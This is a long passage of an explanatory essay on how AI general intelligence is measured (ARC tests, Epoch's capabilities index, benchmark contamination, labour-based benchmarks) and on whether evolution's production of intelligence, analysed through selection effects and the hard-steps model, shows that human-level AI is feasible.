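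This is strong evidence that a machine can master unfamiliar tasks with as little trial and error as people need, which Descartes thought practically impossible. It doesn't settle how intelligent the machine is by Chollet's formula, because counting actions leaves out both the machine's priors, which are enormous in a language model, and the computation it uses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on these tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

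*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that the tests may measure only skill at one class of puzzle. According to the software company MindStudio, the ARC Prize team has itself said that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue written in reply to Chollet, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word.

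### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Most developers measure their models with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, so old and new models have often taken different tests. The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this by using a method that examiners developed for comparing students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, its Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that

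expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and the original ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their values of α are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that goes from 140 to 150 on the index should improve from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

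A computer estimates the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties and slopes together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their tests. The units are arbitrary, like degrees Celsius. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

On this scale, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026 (90 per cent interval 159 to 166). In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, above the previous record of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra. The following week, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would have been about 167 in November 2026.

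The calculation uses no information about release dates, computing power or who made a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, could therefore use the scores to study trends over time without assuming a trend in advance. The fairly steady rise in scores is a finding about the models, or at least about their performance on the benchmarks people chose to write.

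### General factors and ten abilities

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for a g factor, or general factor, in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. They found one, along with a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. Models with more parameters scored higher on the general factor, though with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor reflected intelligence or only what the models had learned.

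Epoch AI did a similar analysis with newer models in late 2025. The main component was again general capability. Models scored high on a second component if they were good at carrying out long tasks with software tools but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI jokingly called this second component "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

A general factor is even less surprising in models than in people. If psychologists tested children aged 4 to 16 together, older children would do better at almost everything, and a strong general factor would appear even if abilities were unrelated among children of the same age. Similarly, training models with more data and computation improves most of their abilities at once. Many public models are also modified copies of one another, so 591 models amount to far fewer independent cases.

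In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from research on people instead. They define AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and they give up to 10 per cent for each of ten abilities:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
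- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it forgot each conversation unless its developers gave it notes.

This profile is more informative than the total, which depends on the decision to weight all ten abilities equally. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90 per cent could still have a kind of amnesia that would severely limit it in most jobs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that definitions of this sort leave open whether doing well on set tasks is enough, or whether a general intelligence must also set its own goals.

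### Training on the test

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, which may include the test questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI checked for this with about 1,200 new school mathematics problems, written to match a popular public set. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, as expected if they had partly memorised the old ones. The best models did about equally well on both sets.

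Testers now keep more of their questions secret. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, says that the testing company Artificial Analysis raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20 to 45 per cent in September 2026.

Hidden questions prevent memorisation, but developers can still train a model on thousands of similar problems. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can inflate its estimates, and sees some evidence that it happens more with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Bostrom had the same worry about selecting networks by their scores on Raven's Matrices. The problem is less serious with dozens of very different tests, because a model trained for all of them has learned a great deal. But nobody can tell from the scores alone how it would do on a task unlike any of the tests.

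### Human tests and strange minds

A test that works for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Someone who can repeat a hundred random digits after one reading has an extraordinary memory, but a language model can do it because the digits are still in its input. In people, IQ scores correlate with many other abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that this correlation is a fact about humans, so a language model with an above-average IQ score need not have the other abilities.

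Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman skills in patterns we don't see in people. They argue that neither one bizarre failure nor one brilliant result is much evidence of a system's overall ability. Critics of image-recognition programs point out that the programs can confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, a mistake no human would make. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that humans fall for optical illusions, and we don't take this as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

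*The Trap of Presumed Equivalence* (Dolgikh, 2024) argues against grading AI on a human scale, partly on the evidence that a GPT model could not answer a scrambled, unpunctuated question about the relative sizes of three made-up things called jax, vax and bax. This kind of puzzle is no longer hard for leading models, so the failure was a poor guide to what later models could do.

### The ladder again

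Chilson and Schwitzgebel also make the more radical claim that general intelligence has no single scale. They accept something like Legg and Hutter's informal definition, but think there are too many possible goals and environments for any one way of weighting them to be correct. For every formula that ranks one system above another, there is an equally plausible formula with a different result.

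When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. Within a week, Artificial Analysis had changed the index's mix of tests twice, and both models scored 53, although neither model had changed. The models also have different strengths. In Journal du Net's comparison, Astra leads by 12 points on a test of scientific computing, and Fable leads by 8 on a set of very hard academic questions.

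The journalist Kevin Kelly made a similar case years earlier in *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017). He compares the ladder of intelligence with the old ladder of being and calls both unscientific. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, so we can't simply place it below us. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also argues that no mind can be general-purpose, because engineers always face trade-offs and a machine that does everything won't do any of it especially well.

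The squirrel example shows only that some minds can't be ranked. If one system does better than another at every task, it scores higher however we weight them. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-4 come close to this, so no sensible change to an index would reverse their order. Kelly's trade-off has also turned out weaker than he expected, because the same language models now lead in programming, mathematics and many other areas. His prediction that no single machine would beat an average person at everything has not been disproved.

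A ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps between systems. *General capability*, an online forum post, argues that the intervals on Epoch AI's index, like those on IQ scales, come from the assumptions of the statistical model. Kelly complained in 2017 that nobody had evidence of intelligence growing exponentially, but whether growth is exponential depends on the units. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Linear growth of 14 points a year on the index would then mean exponential growth in the time horizon, which would double about every four months.

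### LeCun and Hassabis

The best-known dispute about whether general intelligence exists took place in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that it does not, because humans are specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues give the same reason. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and also appealed to what a brain could learn in principle. He said that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but that it is amazing that humans, who evolved as hunter-gatherers, invented chess and jumbo jets.

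LeCun answered that brains can perform only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible tasks that sort images into two groups. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images, or about 10^301,030. Each task assigns a yes or no to every image, so there are 2 to the power of 10^301,030 possible tasks. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections. Describing each with 32 bits takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so there are at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ different brains, far fewer than the number of tasks.

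The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those tasks are arbitrary lists of yes-or-no answers with no pattern to learn, and no system of feasible size could perform them. Legg and Hutter's formula gives them almost no weight. The calculation refutes the claim that humans are universal, but Hassabis had not made that claim. It doesn't show that humans are narrow on tasks with some structure, and Hassabis's appeal to unlimited time and memory doesn't show how broad humans are in practice. LeCun said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, which seems correct.

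### What researchers mean by intelligence

In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers in fields including language processing, machine learning, cognitive science and neuroscience what they mean by "intelligence". Most of the 303 complete responses, collected between November 2024 and January 2025, came from academics. About 86 per cent of respondents chose generalisation as a criterion of intelligence, about 83 per cent chose adaptability, and about 83 per cent chose reasoning.

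Only 29 per cent of respondents agreed that current language models were intelligent, although 40 per cent thought future systems based on similar technology would be. Language models ranked below ants and just above amoebas in the share of respondents who called them intelligent. About 56 per cent of students thought the models were intelligent, while 77 per cent of senior researchers disagreed.

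The survey answers predate most of the results described here, and people who respond to a survey about intelligence may not be typical. The 54 to 59 per cent who thought models lacked generalisation, adaptability or reasoning were judging much weaker systems. The answers about measurement may be less dated. About 62 per cent said no existing test measures intelligence adequately, and the most popular kind of test, favoured by 37 per cent, was one of generalisation, such as Chollet's.

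### Predicting paid work

An index can be useful without being a true scale of intelligence. Credit scores combine unrelated facts about people's finances by a somewhat arbitrary formula, and still predict who will repay a loan. Benchmark scores are useful in the same way if they predict something outside the benchmarks.

The Remote Labor Index is a demanding test of whether AI systems can do freelance work. In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average. An AI system gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

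The best system scored 2.5 per cent at launch. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 16.1 per cent by July 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic put GPT-6 Astra at about 21 per cent, although that model had nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 and on the hardest level of a research mathematics benchmark. A system can evidently do very well on such tests and still fail at most real projects.

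But the scores on Epoch AI's index still predict success at this work fairly well:

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146 | 0.8% |
| Grok 4 | 147 | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 147 | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 159 | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% |

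If we fit the kind of S-shaped curve Epoch AI uses to the first seven models, it predicts scores of about 31 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 49 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Both predictions are 8 to 10 points too high, but they correctly imply a large jump from any score seen by July.

Nine models is a small sample, and part of the agreement must come from newer models being better at almost everything. The index is much less reliable for models of similar capability. GPT-5 had the highest index score of the first four models but completed one fewer project than two of them. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5.5 despite a slightly lower index score.

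The index also works only for systems like those Epoch AI used to build it. The freelancers had completed all of these projects, but most could not answer the mathematics questions that GPT-6 Astra gets right, so no single number on the index would describe them.

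## The argument from evolution and the evidence of life on Earth

Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence without earlier minds to learn from. Since 1950, supporters of AI have argued that if blind variation and selection could do this, people with computers should be able to do it too. The argument needs a premise about how likely evolution was to succeed, which is hard to defend because anyone able to consider the question must live where evolution succeeded, however unlikely that was.

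### From Turing to Chalmers

Turing (1950) suggested writing a program that simulates only a child's mind and then educating it, after estimating how long it would take to program a machine to pass for a person in conversation. He guessed that such a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. Sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits a day, would take about fifty years to write that much, if they discarded nothing.

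Nobody would get the child program right the first time, so an experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped that this would be faster than evolution, because survival is a slow way to measure an advantage and an intelligent experimenter could measure it sooner. The experimenter also wouldn't depend on random mutations, since someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it.

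Turing hoped that a child's brain contains "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, most of an adult's mind comes from education, and an experimenter searching for a program that can learn like a child has little to find. But if evolution put a great deal into the newborn brain, the experimenter has to rediscover it. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his views about machines. The comparison with evolution describes how a search for intelligence could work, but gives little reason to think it would succeed in a reasonable time.

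Some writers have used evolution as evidence that people can create human-level AI. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes a 1976 passage by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and Moravec thought that the existence of several intelligent animals should make us similarly confident about AI. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

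Alfred Russel Wallace would have rejected Chalmers's first premise, but few scientists would now. The second premise is much more controversial and can mean two different things.

### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom call one version the argument from problem difficulty. In outline, it says:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is not hard for evolutionary processes.
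3. If it is not hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before too long.

"Hard" here means that evolution needs extraordinary luck, so that almost no planet with life ever produces human-level intelligence.

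The other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, is more specific about the method:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is not hard for evolutionary processes.
3. Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, the selection that produced us.
4. So by running evolution on computers, we will before long get systems with human-level intelligence.

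The argument from problem difficulty depends most on the step from evolution to engineers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evidence about evolution can't establish how good engineers are, and that anyone who is optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument. Shulman gives some support for this step in his talk slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission are hard for evolution but fairly easy for people, who can plan ahead and use theories. Evolution's success at solving a problem would then set an upper limit on how difficult that problem is for us. But evolution has also solved problems that engineers haven't, since broken bones can heal themselves and no airliner can repair its own cracked wing.

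The argument from evolutionary algorithms assumes that engineers will have enough computing power, but not that they will be especially clever. Shulman and Bostrom roughly estimate that a straightforward repeat of evolution would be infeasible even if computers kept improving at their past rate for another century.

Both versions also assume that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. If it was, engineers repeating the process might have to simulate a vast number of planets to get one success. The assumption seems safe, since evolution did produce intelligence on the one planet we have examined closely.

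### Why our existence is weak evidence

Every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that evolution produced its ancestors, whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain conditions allow observers to exist.

Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. People could have existed without sonar, so if it were very hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that sonar exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers like us. After learning that Earth has sonar, this person should consider the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one. We can't reason about our own intelligence this way, because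 we were certain to observe it whether it was easy or hard to evolve.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for such effects. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main proposals with an example. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

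The Self-Sampling Assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Here that means everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, the chance was 10 in 1,000, or 1/100. The probability of heads is therefore

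(1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101

or about 99 per cent.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you see your room number, you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by a factor of 100, and the two factors cancel.

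| | Probability of heads before you see your room number | Probability of heads once you know you are in rooms 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling Assumption only | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| Self-Indication Assumption added | 1/101 | 1/2 |

If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, then under the Self-Sampling Assumption, learning that intelligence evolved on your planet is not evidence about whether it is hard or easy to evolve, because everyone in the class would learn the same thing. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should still think so.

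Under the Self-Indication Assumption, by contrast, the hypothesis that intelligence is easy to evolve becomes about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely relative to the hard one, because it predicts about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many beings like us. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured the hard hypothesis by a factor of a trillion trillion, the easy one would still be ahead by a factor of 10⁹⁷⁶. There is a limit to how easy it could be, though, because if intelligence usually evolved early, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, in a galaxy with no sign of anyone else.

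The Self-Indication Assumption would rescue the evolutionary argument, but its implications are too strong. If you give any probability above zero to there being infinitely many observers like you, it implies that you should be certain there are. It also makes the biological evidence almost irrelevant, so anyone who wants to learn from the history of life has to look for evidence that also counts under the Self-Sampling Assumption.

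### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that every ability our intelligence required evolved at least once among our own ancestors, but not that any of them evolved again in other lineages. Convergent evolution, in which different lineages evolve the same ability separately, is therefore evidence that the ability isn't very hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny, wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and they can remember, signal to each other visually and use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated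 from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number, and a review that Shulman and Bostrom cite rates them as comparable to non-human great apes.

It seems unlikely that the ravens matched chimpanzees in the cylinder test by chance. According to the 2025 review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, crows and parrots match chimpanzees in cognitive ability, though their brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400 grams.

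These cases make it unlikely that there was a great barrier between the earliest nervous systems and brains as capable as a crow's. That should make us somewhat more confident that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Suppose you first assigned a 50 per cent chance to its not being hard, and a 10 per cent chance to a great barrier at each of five points along the way. If convergence rules out two of these barriers, the probability that intelligence was not hard rises to 50/80, or about 63 per cent.

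Shulman describes three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a flatworm-like ancestor. There may be a hard step between crows or chimpanzees and humans. Or the common ancestor may have had an unusually good brain design, which would explain why so many of its descendants became clever.

### Bird brains and mammal brains

Biologists can look for signs of such a lucky ancestor by asking what birds and mammals inherited. Both groups process sights and sounds with circuits in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the cerebral cortex. The circuits have equivalent structures and functions in the two groups, and scientists have argued for decades about whether they come from a common ancestor.

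Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, traced when and where the neurons in these circuits form in chicks, geckos and mice, and which genes they use. They found that the neurons form at different times and in different brain regions in the three species. Excitatory neurons, which excite other neurons, also begin to differ early in development. These differences are evidence that the circuits evolved separately. In a statement on this study and another in the same journal, released by the Achucarro neuroscience centre in the Basque Country, a researcher says that most excitatory neurons "have evolved in new and different ways in each species".

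Birds and mammals inherited some parts of their brains from a common ancestor. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, a 2026 study of the visual system in birds, notes that most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, are similar in both groups. Labroots (2025) reports that some bird neurons have similar gene activity to neurons in the mammalian hippocampus, which may reflect shared ancestry.

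So the common ancestor seems to have passed on many kinds of cell but not the finished circuits. One lucky circuit is therefore less likely to explain the intelligence of both crows and apes. However, the study compared sensory circuits, not those a crow uses to plan or solve problems. *Conscious birds* describes layers and columns like those of the mammalian cortex in the sensory areas of bird brains, but only there. Other parts of a crow's brain may achieve similar results with a rather different layout.

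### Is the convergence real?

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, think that psychologists have exaggerated how far animal minds have converged. Like Leadbeater and Thornton, they object to searching other species for human abilities. Some researchers have called crows "feathered apes", but nobody calls apes wingless crows or bony octopuses. Barton and Barrett see this one-sided comparison as a hidden form of the old idea of a ladder of nature with humans at the top.

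They also reject the idea that an animal's intelligence can be separated from its senses and movements. The brain has no clear boundary between seeing and thinking. The visual areas beyond the first one in the cortex also help with attention, working memory and numbers. These areas are only 14 per cent as large in macaque monkeys as in humans, while the first visual area is 51 per cent as large. If thinking depends this much on the body, a crow with a beak and an octopus with eight arms probably don't share one general ability that evolved twice. Complicated behaviour can also have simple causes, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of similar mechanisms.

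This criticism weakens claims about what animals have in common more than it weakens the evolutionary argument for AI. Betty got the food, whatever went on in her brain. If evolution has found several ways to solve new problems, such solutions may be easier to find than if there were only one. But Barton and Barrett's argument does make it harder to draw conclusions about human-level intelligence. A crow's intelligence may depend on methods that would never lead to algebra. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, whose methods nobody could easily adapt to other tasks.

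### Shared ancestry and a single success

Even genuine convergence may depend on luck that the lineages share. All of these animals inherited nervous systems from a common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once. Eyes, for example, developed in many lineages with very different structures, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of that ancestor might similarly have made intelligence possible in octopuses, crows and humans, and that feature might have been extraordinarily unlikely to evolve. Earth itself may also be unusually favourable, but that would matter less to an engineer than an unknown feature of the first neurons, because an engineer doesn't need the right geology.

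Human-level intelligence has evolved only once. If it were easy to evolve from something like a crow, we might expect it to have happened several times. One possible explanation is that the first species to reach it prevents others from doing so. Humans have taken over the role of dominant tool-user and caused many extinctions. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, say that we may have "pulled up the ladder" behind us, and note that it is unsettled whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

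This explanation can't account for why no species developed technology before us. But if one had, its members would probably be asking that question instead of us. The first technological species on any planet will find no equals there, whether its kind of intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. It can, however, ask how long it took to appear.

### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared how long intelligence typically takes to evolve with how long a planet stays habitable. If intelligence typically takes much less time, it should have appeared early in Earth's history, but we appeared late. It would be a strange coincidence if the two times were about equal, because biology determines one and the physics of the Sun determines the other. Carter therefore preferred the remaining possibility, that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than planets stay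 habitable. Most planets would then never produce it, and the few that do would probably produce it late in their habitable period.

Carter suggested that the delay comes from a few hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". If each step has a small, constant chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the chance of completing *n* of them by time *t* is approximately

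(*t*/*τ*)ⁿ

where *τ* is a time much longer than the planet's life. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) uses this formula with four hard steps, in which case doubling the time makes success 16 times as likely.

Among planets that succeed before their habitable period, *T*, ends, the share that have succeeded by time *t* is (*t*/*τ*)ⁿ ÷ (*T*/*τ*)ⁿ = (*t*/*T*)ⁿ, which does not depend on the difficulty, *τ*. On these planets, a very rare step is about equally likely to happen at any moment, so *n* steps are distributed like *n* random points on a line. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, so step *k* comes on average at *kT*/(*n* + 1).

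For example, according to the dates used in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), Earth became habitable about 4.2 billion years ago and will stop supporting complex life in about 1 billion years, so *T* is 5.2 billion years. With four hard steps, the average gap is 5.2 ÷ 5 = 1.04 billion years.

| Step | Average time predicted (billion years after the start) | Actual time |
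|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 1.04 | 0.4 |
| Complex cells (eukaryotes) | 2.08 | 2.4 |
| Sexual reproduction | 3.12 | 3.0 |
| Human intelligence | 4.16 | 4.2 |

Life appeared earlier than the first of four random points would on average, but that point would fall at least this early about 27 per cent of the time. The fit is good, although it depends on which milestones we choose. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler listed ten candidates in 1986, and later authors have offered other lists.

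The economist Robin Hanson used an example about locks to explain why *τ* disappears. Suppose people must pick five locks by trial and error within an hour, and you hear only about those who succeed. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In one successful attempt, the three hardest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, so you couldn't tell which was which. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would take only about a quarter of an hour in the successful attempts. We may therefore be able to infer from the timing of evolution roughly how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

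The time left at the end should also be about one gap long. Carter first thought that Earth would stay habitable for about 10 billion years, which suggested only one or two hard steps. He later raised the number to five or six because, under newer climate models, complex life has only about another billion years left. Some recent estimates are as high as 1.9 billion years, which would make *T* 6.1 billion years and lower the best estimate to about two steps.

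The model rules out a large number of hard steps more firmly. According to Shulman and Bostrom, with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, only 21 per cent of successful planets would have succeeded as early as Earth did. With a hundred hard steps and the dates in the table, the figure is (4.2/5.2)¹⁰⁰, or about one in two billion. So the evolution of our ancestors from the first cell can't have depended on a long series of extremely unlikely events. Under the model, it is also very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If human intelligence was the last of four hard steps, the chance that another also occurred in that period is less than 1 per cent.

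The model can fail to account for one kind of bad luck. Nervous systems might evolve easily, but most designs might be unable to evolve into a human-level brain, and the first design to appear might leave no room for others. Most planets would then never produce human-level intelligence, but the history of the few that did would look ordinary. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* suggests that rare steps may even happen sooner when they compete with a faster route to a dead end, plausibly because we see only the planets where the rare step came first.

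### Extraordinary luck or a slow planet?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated how long each of up to four transitions would typically take, without assuming that the transitions were hard. For each one, they started by considering typical times from a few minutes to ten billion billion years, giving every tenfold range equal probability. They then updated these probabilities using the fossil dates and corrected for the fact that only successful planets have observers.

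With four transitions, the probability that a planet like Earth had a better than 1 in 100 chance of producing intelligence in time fell from 18 per cent before the update to 0.03 per cent after it. The probability that the chance was better than one in a trillion fell from 39 to 1.4 per cent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that intelligent life is exceptionally rare, though they acknowledge that the Self-Indication Assumption would undermine this result.

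The dates are strong evidence against short typical times, because a transition that usually takes a million years would be very unlikely to take a billion. But the dates fit all typical times much longer than Earth's habitable period about equally well, so the starting assumptions determine the estimate of how rare intelligence is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that, with four transitions, typical times would have to be capped at about 16 billion years for there to be even a 10 per cent probability that planets like Earth have a better than 1 in 10 chance of producing intelligent life. They consider such a low limit unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about these transitions.

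Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. Carter assumed that evolution could have produced us at any time, but for most of Earth's history the air contained too little oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, so people could have lived here for only the last 9 per cent of Earth's history. Open fires need even more, about 88 per cent of today's level. Complex cells and animals also need some oxygen, though much less.

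This greatly changes Carter's coincidence. If the period in which humans could evolve began 400 million years ago and will end in a billion years, we appeared 29 per cent of the way through it, which is not especially late.

Mills and colleagues also doubt that a step must be improbable if it seems to have happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired the parts of their cells that capture sunlight by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long believed that this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar with different bacteria, only about 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plant, so if it had died out a billion years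 ago, we would probably never have known about it. The first lineage to take a step may also have prevented others from repeating it, by occupying the available space or changing the environment. For example, the first living things probably needed air without oxygen, and their descendants added oxygen to it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested the effect of oxygen by allowing the last two transitions to happen only after the air and the land were ready. Rapid transitions became more likely, but the probability that intelligence had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving was still above 60 per cent. This result also depends on the prior probability of extremely slow transitions.

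Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their alternative requires the changes in the environment to have been likely too, since otherwise the rise of oxygen would be a hard step. Oxygen also can't explain when life began or when photosynthesis evolved, and the other explanations they consider for these, such as the cooling of the oceans, are uncertain. An environment that permits intelligence doesn't necessarily produce it, so the last 400 million years still need an explanation. Mills and colleagues have shown that Earth's history is compatible with intelligence being fairly likely, while Snyder-Beattie and colleagues have shown that it is also compatible with intelligence being extremely rare.

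Astronomers may be able to narrow down which steps toward intelligence were hard. If many Earth-like planets turn out to have oxygen-rich atmospheres, then neither the origin of life nor photosynthesis is likely to have been a hard step.

### Steps that engineers can skip

This disagreement matters more for the search for aliens than for AI. Engineers already have computers, so they don't need to repeat the origin of life, complex cells or sex. If those were the hard steps, intelligent life could be extremely rare even though any planet with simple animals had a good chance of producing it. The important question for AI is whether a hard step came after the first nervous systems. Convergent evolution makes a hard step unlikely up to the level of crows and octopuses, but the timing evidence doesn't rule out one between apes and humans. Carter's original list included such a step, a final breakthrough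 in the development of the brain.

Language is the most obvious candidate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky's view that human language depends on an operation called merge, which joins two items into a unit that can itself be joined to others. If merge required many genetic changes that were useless separately, the whole combination would have had to arise by chance. With 40 changes, each as likely to be absent as present, the odds would be about one in a trillion. Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argue instead that natural selection built language gradually, as it built the eye, which would not have required such an unlikely combination.

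A review quoted by Mills and colleagues found no higher cognitive ability in humans that lacks some precursor in other animals. That fits a gradual path better, but it doesn't rule out a rare combination of existing abilities. Shulman cautions that if there was no hard step near the end of that path, AI might go from the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee to that of a human with little warning.

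## How much computation it would take to repeat evolution

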